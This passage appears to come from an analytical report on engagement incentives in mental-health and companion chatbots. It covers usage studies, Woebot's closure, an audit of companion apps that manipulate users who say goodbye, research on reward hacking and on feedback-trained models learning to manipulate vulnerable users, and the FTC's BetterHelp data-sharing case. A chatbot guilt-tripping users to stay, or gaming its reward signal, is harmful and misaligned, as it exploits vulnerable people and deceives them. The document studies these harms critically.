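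The newest figures come from *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026), which analyzed 5,082 US subscribers to Mental, an app marketed mainly to men, between October 2024 and March 2026. About 31% had only one session with its chatbot, while 25% had ten or more. These figures aren't directly comparable with a 3.3% retention rate, which looks much worse, because everyone in the sample had paid and had tried the chatbot at least once, and the study counted sessions over many months instead of checking use on a particular day.

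The study also reports that users returned after 92.6% of sessions. This figure counts sessions rather than people, so someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns, while someone who quit after one adds none. Users returned after about 88% of the sessions they rated one star out of five, which may mean they needed support and had nowhere else to go. McAlister and colleagues, whose research firm had the app's maker as a client, acknowledge that frequent returns may reflect overreliance on the chatbot.

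### Whether more use means more benefit

In trials of apps for depression and anxiety, people who used an app more improved only slightly more, so a company that increases engagement can't assume it is helping its users. Linardon and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of these apps. The trials tested 73 links between a measure of use and a symptom, and 16 were statistically significant. Across the 13 trials with enough data to combine, the correlation between use and improvement was 0.16, which means that differences in use accounted for less than 3% of the differences in improvement. The correlation fell to 0.11 when the reviewers assumed no effect in seven trials that had reported a nonsignificant link without giving numbers.

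Heavier users did slightly better, but not necessarily because of the app. People who are already improving may have more energy for the exercises, or may credit the app and keep using it. The type of use may matter too. Improvement had a correlation of 0.19 with activities completed and 0.12 with number of sessions, though with so few trials the difference could be chance. Only two of the 28 trials involved a chatbot.

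*The Digital Mirror* reports that 210 patients took part in a trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, and that treatment lasted a month. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that symptoms fell more among users than among people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that access to a carefully supervised chatbot can help. It doesn't show that more use helps more, because the researchers randomized access and not the amount of use. A person also monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, and few companies that make consumer apps could afford that.

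OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomized study of ChatGPT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They paid participants $100 and compared text, an engaging voice and a neutral voice, as well as personal, impersonal and open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the results, adjusted for daily time with the chatbot. Participants ended the study slightly less lonely (a coefficient of −0.02) but also socialized slightly less with other people (−0.02). Emotional dependence on the chatbot rose (0.10), as did problematic use (0.04).

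The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socializing. They are less likely to explain growing dependence on a chatbot. For dependence, as for the other outcomes, the study did not assign participants to use the chatbot more or less.

A smaller study suggests that total use may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) surveyed 112 users of Mental who had completed at least five sessions. People whose sessions were long and clustered on certain days averaged 2.7 on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 and 3.5 on a depression scale from 0 to 24. Those whose sessions were short and evenly spread averaged 10.0 and 10.6.

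The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the anxiety or the brief daily check-ins came first. Anxious people may check in every day because they are anxious, while people who feel well return only when something goes wrong. Either way, a company that judged its app by steady daily use would count the worst-off group as a success.

### Enough use to get the result

Health researchers call the amount of use that an app should aim for *effective engagement*, which *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change* defines as "sufficient engagement to achieve the intended outcomes". The paper, which gives the recommendations of an international workshop, adds that one thorough session may be enough for some people, while others may need brief prompts for years. Developers therefore have to find the right amount by experiment for each program and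 each kind of user.

Baumel and colleagues found that median retention on day 30 was 0.0% for breathing exercise apps, 4.7% for meditation apps and 6.1% for mood trackers. They suggest that someone who has learned a breathing exercise no longer needs an app to do it, whereas guided meditations are meant for repeated use. This is plausible, but the data can't show whether people left because they had learned the exercise or because they got bored.

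A company could find out whether continued use helps its users by asking them, and whether it asks is a fair test of what it is designing for. Other tests only require using the app. One is whether the app suggests cutting down or stopping once a user's anxiety scores return to normal and stay there, or unlocks another program instead. Others are whether reminders end with the course or become more frequent as the user loses interest, whether canceling takes one step or eight, and whether a companion chatbot lets its user say goodbye or tries to talk her out of it.

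Other evidence is inside the company, including whether its staff have worked out how many sessions most people need before they improve, and whether they record a subscriber who left in good health as a success or a loss. The most revealing evidence is what the company chooses to release when one version in an A/B test keeps more subscribers and the other relieves more symptoms.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A person with recurrent depression may have good reason to keep a mood diary for ten years, and an app that urged her to stop would serve her badly. The tests also work poorly for companion chatbots, because friendship, unlike treatment, has no point of completion. For these chatbots, it makes more sense to ask whether the user is sleeping, working and seeing other people.

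Woebot did fairly well on the tests outsiders could apply. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told Schweizer Monat in *People are more willing to disclose to an AI* that conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes and that "once a user feels better, there’s no need to continue the conversation." Woebot Labs promised in its App Store listing that the chatbot would check in every day. The two statements are compatible if daily practice is part of a course, but neither shows whether the check-ins stopped once someone had recovered.

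### Users, employers, insurers and grants

Darcy attributed Woebot's restraint partly to its business model. She said the company did not sell to consumers partly because it did not want to make money the way the attention economy does, by keeping people in the product as long as possible. Instead, healthcare providers paid for the app and gave it to patients as they saw fit.

When users pay for a chatbot themselves, the company has a reason to make it useful, because they can cancel if it doesn't help. But the company also loses that income when they recover. Talkspace, an online therapy company, offers an AI guide called Tee for $19.99 a month after a free week. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Talkspace's chief executive is still working out the pricing and hopes to sell Tee to employers as well, and it is unclear whether insurers will pay for it.

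An employer does not lose money when an employee recovers and stops using the app, and may gain a healthier worker. But the employer can't easily see who has recovered, so when the contract is up for renewal it may ask how many employees used the app, which again gives the app's maker a reason to maximize engagement. Employees may also wonder what their employer can find out about them through the app.

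Insurers have the best financial reason to want recovery, because they pay for the treatment that follows if an app fails. But they also have a reason to offer a cheap chatbot to someone who needs a therapist, and they may still pay for the app by the month. Woebot Health's *Payer Woebot for Adolescents Informational Booklet* (2024) offered health plans a monthly subscription and quoted a grateful user who said, "I could message Woebot all day and all night". One testimonial is weak evidence of how the company designed its product, but it is hard to square with Darcy's remarks about brief use. A contract that paid for lasting improvement would fit the insurer's interest better, but the two sides would have to agree on how to measure it. Woebot Health also reports Darcy's view that startups must show how much money they save, which is hard for preventive care because the savings may come much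 later.

Grants remove the need for subscribers. Darcy's slides for an *AI and Neuroscience Workshop* list US government funding for a randomized trial of Woebot for substance use disorders, running from 2019 to 2024. Researchers on a grant still want people to stay, since dropouts weaken a trial, but their purpose is to gain knowledge. A participant who overlooks this has the therapeutic misconception in its original form. Grants also end, usually before anyone has found another way to fund the product.

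### Why Woebot closed

Woebot launched in 2017, and 1.5 million people used it while it was free on the App Store. The company later restricted it to people with an access code from a provider, employer or other partner, and then announced that the app would close on June 30, 2025. The company had raised $123 million, according to New Atlas' *Therapy shock*. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) lists partnerships with a children's hospital system and other healthcare companies.

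Darcy told the health news site STAT that she made the decision because meeting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for marketing authorization was costly and difficult (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). The agency had also given no guidance on how to test products that use large language models, which the company wanted to add. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* likewise cites regulatory uncertainty, along with a growing preference for chatbots that generate their own replies over scripted ones like Woebot.

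Woebot's closure shows that a product with clinical trials, a large audience and a founder who disapproved of the attention economy could still fail to cover its costs. Darcy had seen this risk and told Schweizer Monat, "We have to hope that this is a business model that works out." The closure is not evidence that Woebot lost to apps that were better at holding people's attention, because neither account mentions users leaving and users were not paying for subscriptions.

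Financial and safety reasons can be hard to separate in such decisions. Joe Braidwood closed another therapy chatbot, Yara AI, the same year, saying it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the company had also run out of money in July.

Woebot Health survived the closure of its app. Aguilar reports that a team of nine was working on a new product and planned to avoid the FDA this time.

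## What companion apps do to keep people talking

An outsider can test a companion chatbot's design by saying goodbye to it and reading the reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports this test on six popular apps, followed by experiments on how such replies affect people.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since a user can just close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a general chatbot that dates from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness. The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users say goodbye more often, but part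 of the pattern may come from searching whole conversations, since a stray "bye" is more likely to appear in a long one.

Even at 11%, goodbyes are common enough for a company to exploit. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that a goodbye is "a voluntary signal that you’re about to leave the app", and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on it.

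### The audit of six apps

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write the users' side of the audited conversations. After four exchanges they sent a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's answer. They collected 200 answers per app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers then read every answer and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative.

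They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's answers manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish and comes from 374 of the other five apps' 1,000 answers. Including Flourish's 200 answers lowers the rate to about 31%. Both figures give every app equal weight however many people use it, so neither is the chance that a typical user will get such a reply.

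The abstract misleadingly calls these "real farewells", but no real user was leaving. GPT-4o also had instructions to be engaging and ask follow-up questions, so each chatbot was answering an eager partner who left abruptly after a few messages. "You're leaving already?" makes more sense there than after a two-hour conversation. The audit shows that the apps use these tactics with strangers, but it can't show how they treat someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

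De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative answers into six tactics. The most common, "premature exit", appeared in 34% of them and suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), which the researchers call emotional neglect. In 20%, it pressured the user with questions. In 16%, it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie or one more thing to say, which the researchers call a fear-of-missing-out (FOMO) hook. In 13%, it wrote as though it could physically stop the user, for example by grabbing their arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers combined tactics.

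A reader might reasonably object to counting the premature exit replies as manipulation, since a friend who says "leaving already?" is usually just being polite. Without any of the answers that used that tactic, 246 of the five apps' 1,000 answers, or about a quarter, would still count as manipulative.

### Why people stayed

The researchers then ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. Each person then sent a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for staying but didn't know about it beforehand.

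The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from the third experiment, in which other people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that gave that kind of reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
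| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The FOMO hook ("Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing") had the largest effect. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after the friendly goodbye. That is almost 16 times as many, or an increase of a little over 14 times, which is where the paper gets its claim that manipulative farewells raise activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a friendly goodbye. With the hook, people sent three or four more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. Some of that is ordinary turn-taking, since a person who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask for it.

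Afterwards, people rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics, but not the increase in time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that people stayed, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but could not assign the feelings.

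They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of these, people repeated that they wanted to go. In 43%, they were polite. For example, one person whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

The second experiment tested only the FOMO hook, on 1,160 people who had talked with Jessie for either five or fifteen minutes. The hook worked equally well after both durations. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at around 57. People stayed longer without expecting more enjoyment, so OpenAI's argument that people return to what helps them would apply poorly here.

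### Which tactics may drive users away

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an invented app called Companiona. The three cruder tactics (physical restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond) raised people's intention to leave well above its level after a neutral "Okay. That's all for now". Premature exit and the FOMO hook made no significant difference. People who read the cruder tactics also said they would be more likely to criticize the app publicly.

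The participants judged an app they had never used from a single message, so the results don't show how many real subscribers would cancel. Someone fond of a companion might forgive a needy message, or even like it. But if the results hold, a company that cares about customer lifetime value should avoid the pleading and keep the hook, which produced the most extra use and no measurable rise in people's intention to cancel.

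De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in the third experiment rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed it without minding much. Noticing may still offer some protection, since the abstract for a webinar on the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

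### What Flourish shows

Flourish is the only one of the six apps designed for wellness and mental health, so it is the closest to the products that people might compare with medical care. The apps that used the tactics mostly sell companionship and entertainment. The audit therefore provides the least evidence of a hidden purpose in the kind of app for which the analogy with medical research is strongest.

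Flourish is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. De Freitas and colleagues predicted that it would not manipulate departing users, and they found no case in 200 attempts. This is good evidence that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and then let the user leave.

The audit can't show that Flourish's legal form explains its rate of zero, because Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a trial report partly written by company employees, says that psychologists wrote all the chatbot's prompts and that the chatbot encourages users to connect with other people. Flourish has one character, a coach called Sunnie, while several of the other apps offer millions of characters for role-play. At the time of the audit, it was also the only one of the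 six apps without paid extras, so it had less to gain from longer chats. Any of these differences could explain the zero. Rates among the other five apps ran from 13.5% to 59%, so something besides being a public benefit corporation must matter a great deal. Isolating the effect of legal form would require comparing several public benefit corporations with ordinary companies that make similar wellness apps.

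Cachia and colleagues disclose that De Freitas advises Flourish and holds shares in the company, which is a conflict of interest. The two authors who judged Flourish's replies agreed on every one, and the result may well be right, but an independent audit would be more convincing.

An app that lets people leave a conversation gracefully can still try to bring them back the next day. Flourish awards badges, counts streaks and sends optional notifications "to encourage consistent engagement". Its App Store page now lists subscriptions, several at $12.99 a month, and according to its privacy label, the company may use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps.

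The app also seems to do some good. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to get access to it or join a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app reported slightly more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Comparison with a waiting list can't rule out that students felt better because they expected to, but they got these results while using the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

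### How a chatbot can learn to resist a goodbye

A company that trains a chatbot on engagement can end up with one that pleads with users to stay, even if nobody wrote a pleading line. Chai's 2023 system shows how this could happen. It usually wrote four drafts of each reply and sent the one its reward model scored highest. Under the simplest labeling rule that Irvine and colleagues used, the last chatbot reply in every conversation gets a 0, because the user wrote nothing after it, and every earlier reply gets a 1. A reply such as "Take care, sleep well" is nearly always the last one, so it nearly always gets a 0, while "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" usually draws an answer and gets a 1. With enough examples like these, the reward model will score the attempt to prolong the conversation above the goodbye, and the app will send it whenever it is among the drafts. The paper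 doesn't discuss goodbyes, but its labeling rule would tend to produce this result.

The same paper shows that longer conversations and higher retention are partly separate goals. A reward model trained on whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention at day 30 by 12.1%. Another, trained on whether users accepted a reply without asking for a different one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two signals raised retention the most, by 30.3%. A company that wants people to come back therefore has some reason to prefer replies that satisfy them over replies that only keep them talking longer.

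*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant, Meta AI, to write replies that users were more likely to mark with a heart. Users do this about once in a thousand replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million labeled replies to predict hearts, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the highest weight for hearts got 28% more of them than the version with a weight of 0. The biggest gains came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

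People often give a heart as a pleasant conversation ends, so the chatbot trained on hearts learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case the chatbot answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The helpfulness score also dropped by 16% in the version that gave hearts the most weight. The same method can produce a chatbot that keeps people talking or one that ends conversations too soon, depending on which user action the developers reward.

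*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying side effect. The researchers trained a chatbot on approval ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly when it gave that support, so it learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

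The researchers wrote signs of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, and real vulnerable people may be harder to identify. But the result exposes a weakness in audits like the one of the six apps, in which GPT-4o played a cheerful stranger. A chatbot that behaved badly only with dependent users could pass such an audit.

### Intent, imitation or by-product

The audit can't show why the apps answered as they did. De Freitas and colleagues mention developers' instructions, optimization and side effects of training as possible causes, and leave the question to future research. Elsewhere they write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which goes beyond their evidence.

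Some companies may have told their chatbots to resist goodbyes. Developers normally give a companion written instructions about its personality, and one added sentence would be enough to make it do this. The researchers could not see the five companies' instructions, so they could not determine whether any of them did.

Chatbots may also be copying people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models learn from internet text and novels that contain examples of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out. Irvine and colleagues deliberately trained Chai's chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Chatbots could be copying possessive lovers in fiction, who grab people by the arm, or polite hosts in real life, who ask guests whether they have to leave so soon.

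On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such apps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which estimates from real transcripts how companion chatbots respond to users, found no dominant strategy on Character.ai and suggests that this is because the app mixes so many user-created personalities. Someone who asks for a jealous boyfriend and gets one can hardly say that the company misled her. But imitation does not explain why the rate on Character.ai was less than half that on PolyBuzz and Talkie. The characters may have been different. Some apps may also promote the characters that keep people talking longest, in which case the company is selecting for engagement even though users wrote the characters.

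Optimization could also produce clinging replies, as we can see from Chai's labeling rule. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, even though it has published evidence of training for engagement. Its methods may have changed between 2023 and the audit, but engagement training alone probably doesn't explain the differences between apps.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that regulators should judge companion chatbots by their impact, not their intended use, because products that harm health can escape medical rules if their makers did not design them for medical purposes. It also argues that a company that makes a less addictive product will lose users to rivals. The experiments give this some support for the FOMO hook, but pleading and threats might lose a company more users than they keep.

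The cause of a chatbot's clinging goodbyes matters to the claim that these apps have a hidden purpose. If developers wrote the clinging into the chatbot's instructions, or chose replies because they prolonged conversations, they were designing for engagement, even if nobody intended the chatbot's exact words. If the chatbot learned its goodbyes from novels and nobody measured their effect, the company was careless, but the replies are weak evidence of what it was trying to achieve. If the company later learns that the replies lengthen sessions and keeps them for that reason, engagement has become its target.

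## How BetterHelp used therapy intake data for advertising

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a complaint alleging that BetterHelp, a platform that connects customers with human therapists, had used data from people seeking therapy to advertise itself. BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the case never went to trial. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and can demand a company's records and question its staff, so its investigators could learn more about BetterHelp than outsiders can about companion chatbots. Outsiders can't tell why a companion chatbot pleads with people to stay, because its instructions and test results are inside the company.

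BetterHelp charged $60 to $90 a week and took in more than $720 million in 2021. Besides its main site, it ran Faithful Counseling for Christians, Pride Counseling for LGBTQ people, Teen Counseling for 13- to 18-year-olds, and several others.

### The questionnaire and the promises

Each site sent new visitors to an intake questionnaire. Many had to say whether they felt overwhelming sadness, had thoughts of hurting themselves, took medication or had been in therapy before. BetterHelp then asked for a name or nickname, an email address, a phone number and an emergency contact, then a credit card. Visitors who left when they saw the price had already answered the questions and often given an email address. Teenagers answered the questions before BetterHelp had their parents' consent.

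BetterHelp made several promises about this information, which the FTC compared with what the company did.

| What BetterHelp told people | Where and when | What the FTC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "will stay private between you and your counselor" | Beside the question about medication, August 2017 to December 2020 | BetterHelp told Facebook how people had answered questions about past therapy and money |
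| Email addresses are "kept strictly private" | Sign-up pages of the Christian, LGBTQ and teen sites, August 2017 to December 2020 | BetterHelp gave thousands of these addresses to advertising platforms |
| "We never sell or rent any information you share with us" | Banner on every page, September to October 2020 | BetterHelp was still disclosing information for advertising, and did so until December 2020 |
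| BetterHelp discloses data only for limited purposes, such as running the service | Privacy policy, November 2018 to September 2020 | BetterHelp disclosed data for advertising and let the platforms use it for their own research |
| A seal reading "HIPAA", after the medical privacy law | Every page, September 2013 to December 2020 | No government agency or other outside body had checked BetterHelp's compliance |

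In September 2020, BetterHelp changed its privacy policy to say that it might disclose information for advertising. The link to the policy was in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. For the next few months, the policy contradicted the questionnaire, which still promised privacy in large type. BetterHelp then narrowed the questionnaire's promise from "any information" to "this information" and then to "your health information", and removed it in October 2021.

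### How a scrambled email address still identifies someone

BetterHelp sent data to Facebook in two ways, the simpler of which was uploading lists of email addresses. The lists from 2017 and 2018 contained over 7 million addresses, and Facebook matched over 4 million of them to user accounts.

BetterHelp hashed the addresses before sending them. Hashing uses a mathematical function to turn text into a string of letters and numbers. Technologists at the FTC explain that a hash looks random and that nobody can easily work out the original text from the hash alone, but the same text always produces the same hash.

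Suppose Mary signs up for therapy on BetterHelp with the same email address she used to open her Facebook account. BetterHelp puts the address through a standard function called SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters, and uploads that string to Facebook instead of the address. Facebook puts its own copy of the address through SHA-256 and gets the same string. It matches the two strings and learns that Mary is on BetterHelp's list.

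Meta's *Customer File Custom Audiences*, a guide for advertisers from Facebook's parent company, describes this comparison and gives the same address and hash as an example. Advertisers must first delete stray spaces and change capitals to lowercase, because even a small difference would change the hash and cause Facebook to miss the match.

Facebook therefore doesn't need to reverse the hash to identify Mary if it already has her email address. Hashing makes a stolen file less useful to a thief, and the FTC accepts that BetterHelp used it for this reason. It also hides Mary's address from Facebook if she has never given it to Facebook, which may explain many of the roughly 3 million people Facebook couldn't match.

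A matched email address also revealed that its owner had taken steps to get therapy, because BetterHelp collected addresses only from people who had done so. The FTC therefore treated each address as health information.

### What the tracking pixels reported

BetterHelp also used tracking pixels, pieces of code that an advertising company supplies and a website owner adds to its pages. Early ones were tiny invisible images, according to the FTC's technologists, but modern ones can report which pages someone visits, what they click and even what they type into a form. *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone set up Meta's pixel on the news site TechCrunch by choosing which details to collect and pasting a few lines of code into the site. When a reader signs up for the newsletter, the code silently sends their email address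 to Meta.

The pixels on BetterHelp's sites sent records called Events to Facebook, which showed that a visitor had created an account, started paying or answered a question in a certain way. Each Event came with an email address, an IP address (which identifies an internet connection) or another identifier so that Facebook could connect it to a Facebook account.

BetterHelp gave the Events about questionnaire answers neutral names. If a visitor said she had been in therapy before, Facebook received an Event called "AddToWishlist", which suggested she had saved a product for later. In July 2018, according to the complaint, a junior marketing analyst told a Facebook employee what the name meant. The neutral name would have offered little protection even without this disclosure, because Facebook's software can look for people who resemble the "AddToWishlist" group without anyone knowing what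 the group has in common.

The complaint gives these figures for the main disclosures:

| Recipient | Period | What BetterHelp shared | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | October 2017 | Email addresses of all current and former users | Nearly 2 million |
| Facebook | November 2018 to March 2020 | That they had been in therapy before | Over 1.5 million |
| Facebook | October 2018 to November 2020 | That they called their finances "good" or "fair" | Over 3.5 million |
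| Facebook | January to December 2020 | That they had become paying users | Over 180,000 |
| Snapchat | January 2019 | Email and IP addresses | About 5.6 million |
| Criteo, an advertising company | July 2018 to January 2019 | Email addresses | Over 70,000 |
| Pinterest | August 2019 to September 2020 | Email addresses | Not given |

The same person can appear in several rows, so the figures don't add up to a total number of people. The figures also don't include answers about suicidal thoughts or medication. The FTC refers to "certain" questionnaire responses, and it says the ones Facebook received were about past therapy and finances.

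### From patients to people who resemble them

BetterHelp used the data partly for retargeting, which means showing advertisements to people who have already visited a site. In January 2018 it told Facebook about more than 70,000 people who had created accounts but hadn't paid, so that Facebook could show them more advertisements. With the October 2017 list, BetterHelp instead wanted to show its current and former users advertisements asking them to refer their Facebook friends.

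BetterHelp also used its customers' data to find potential customers on Facebook. An advertiser gives Facebook a seed list, and Facebook builds a "lookalike audience" of people with similar characteristics. Under the current rules in Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, the seed list needs at least 100 people, and the advertiser can choose the most similar 1% of a country's users (2 million people if the country had 200 million users) or a broader 5%. BetterHelp uploaded over 15,000 users' email addresses for this purpose between January and October 2018. The FTC says that using email addresses and information about past therapy in this way brought in tens of thousands of paying users between 2018 and 2020.

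Someone in a lookalike audience may never have visited BetterHelp. She sees an advertisement for therapy because Facebook has worked out that she resembles people who sought it. The advertising depends on what those people disclosed, but the idea of a misconception doesn't apply to her because she hasn't misunderstood any product.

The most troubling example is Pride Counseling, whose questionnaire let people say that their LGBTQ identity was contributing to their mental health concerns. BetterHelp used information about some 600,000 visitors and users who had said so to identify their common traits through Facebook, then advertised to people with similar traits.

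The platforms could also use the data for their own purposes, because BetterHelp had accepted their standard terms. Facebook's terms allowed Facebook to use Event data for research and to improve its products, and the FTC says it did so.

The FTC's complaint describes a company that was eager for customers and careless about how it got them. In 2017, BetterHelp gave most decisions about Facebook advertising to a junior analyst, a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing. Neither the analyst nor the head of marketing regularly read the privacy policy. But carelessness doesn't explain how BetterHelp responded after journalists reported the data sharing in February 2020. When customers complained, the company gave its customer service staff scripted replies saying that it did not share customers' protected health information with outside companies, which the FTC says was false.

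### The 2023 order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, which the agency used for refunds. It also forbids BetterHelp to share information about a person's treatment with any outside company for advertising, and it counts having an account as treatment information. That appears to rule out both retargeting and uploading customer lists to find similar people to advertise to.

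BetterHelp must get a person's express consent before sharing their personal data with an outside company for most other purposes, and a clause in a privacy policy doesn't count as consent. It had 90 days to tell the platforms to delete the data they had received without consent, including hashed data, and to ask for written confirmation. It must also publish a schedule of how long it keeps each kind of data and why, and may not keep any of it indefinitely. An independent assessor will check its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

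BetterHelp had deleted some of the data from the platforms' advertising tools before the settlement, but according to the complaint, copies remained in the platforms' underlying databases. The order requires BetterHelp to ask the platforms to delete the data, but it does not require them to comply. It also can't undo any improvements Facebook had already made to its software using the data.

The refunds were small. The FTC (2024) notified about 800,000 people who had paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020. The first round of payments totaled nearly $5.2 million. According to the FTC's refund page, more than 534,000 people who accepted those payments were due to share another $2.6 million. A person who received both got roughly $15, a quarter of the price of BetterHelp's cheapest week of therapy. People who had answered the questionnaire but never paid got nothing, although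 many of the disclosures were about them. BetterHelp's $7.8 million payment equaled about four days of its revenue at the 2021 rate.

### BetterHelp's reply

BetterHelp responded that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that it had used "limited, encrypted information" to make its advertising more relevant. It called this an "industry-standard practice" among large health providers. It said it had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers, and that nobody had ever paid it for information about its members.

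The FTC's order included a notice for BetterHelp to email to its users, telling them that the company had not shared their communications with their therapists, including messages, transcripts and journal entries. The claim that BetterHelp gave Facebook people's therapy sessions is therefore wrong.

The statement about payment may well be true too, but it is about a different complaint. BetterHelp paid Facebook for advertising and sent the data to improve it, so it could make money from the information and still say it never sold it. A visitor who read "never sell or rent" in the banner would probably have assumed her information stayed with BetterHelp.

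"Encrypted" is misleading if it refers to the hashed addresses. An encrypted message can normally be read only with a key, but Facebook could identify Mary from the hash without one. Meta and Google encourage this confusion. Kieserman and colleagues found that both companies describe hashing as a way to protect privacy, and Meta still tells advertisers to hash customer data "to maintain privacy".

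The claim about industry practice is partly right. Kieserman and colleagues examined 40,150 websites and found Meta's pixel on 28.2% of them. Among health sites with the pixel, 30.8% had set it to collect details such as email addresses from forms, compared with 68% of those in less sensitive fields. These figures suggest that the technique is common on health sites but far from universal, though they come from years after BetterHelp's conduct, and health sites may have become more cautious since the case. A company that follows common practice can still break its own promises. The FTC has continued to bring such cases, including one against Hims & Hers, which calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

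### Right about the care, wrong about the data

Suppose a woman joined BetterHelp in 2019 because she was depressed. She correctly believed that a licensed therapist would treat her and try to help. Nothing in the complaint suggests that advertising influenced which therapist she got or what the therapist said. But she also believed, mistakenly, that her intake answers would stay between her and the therapist.

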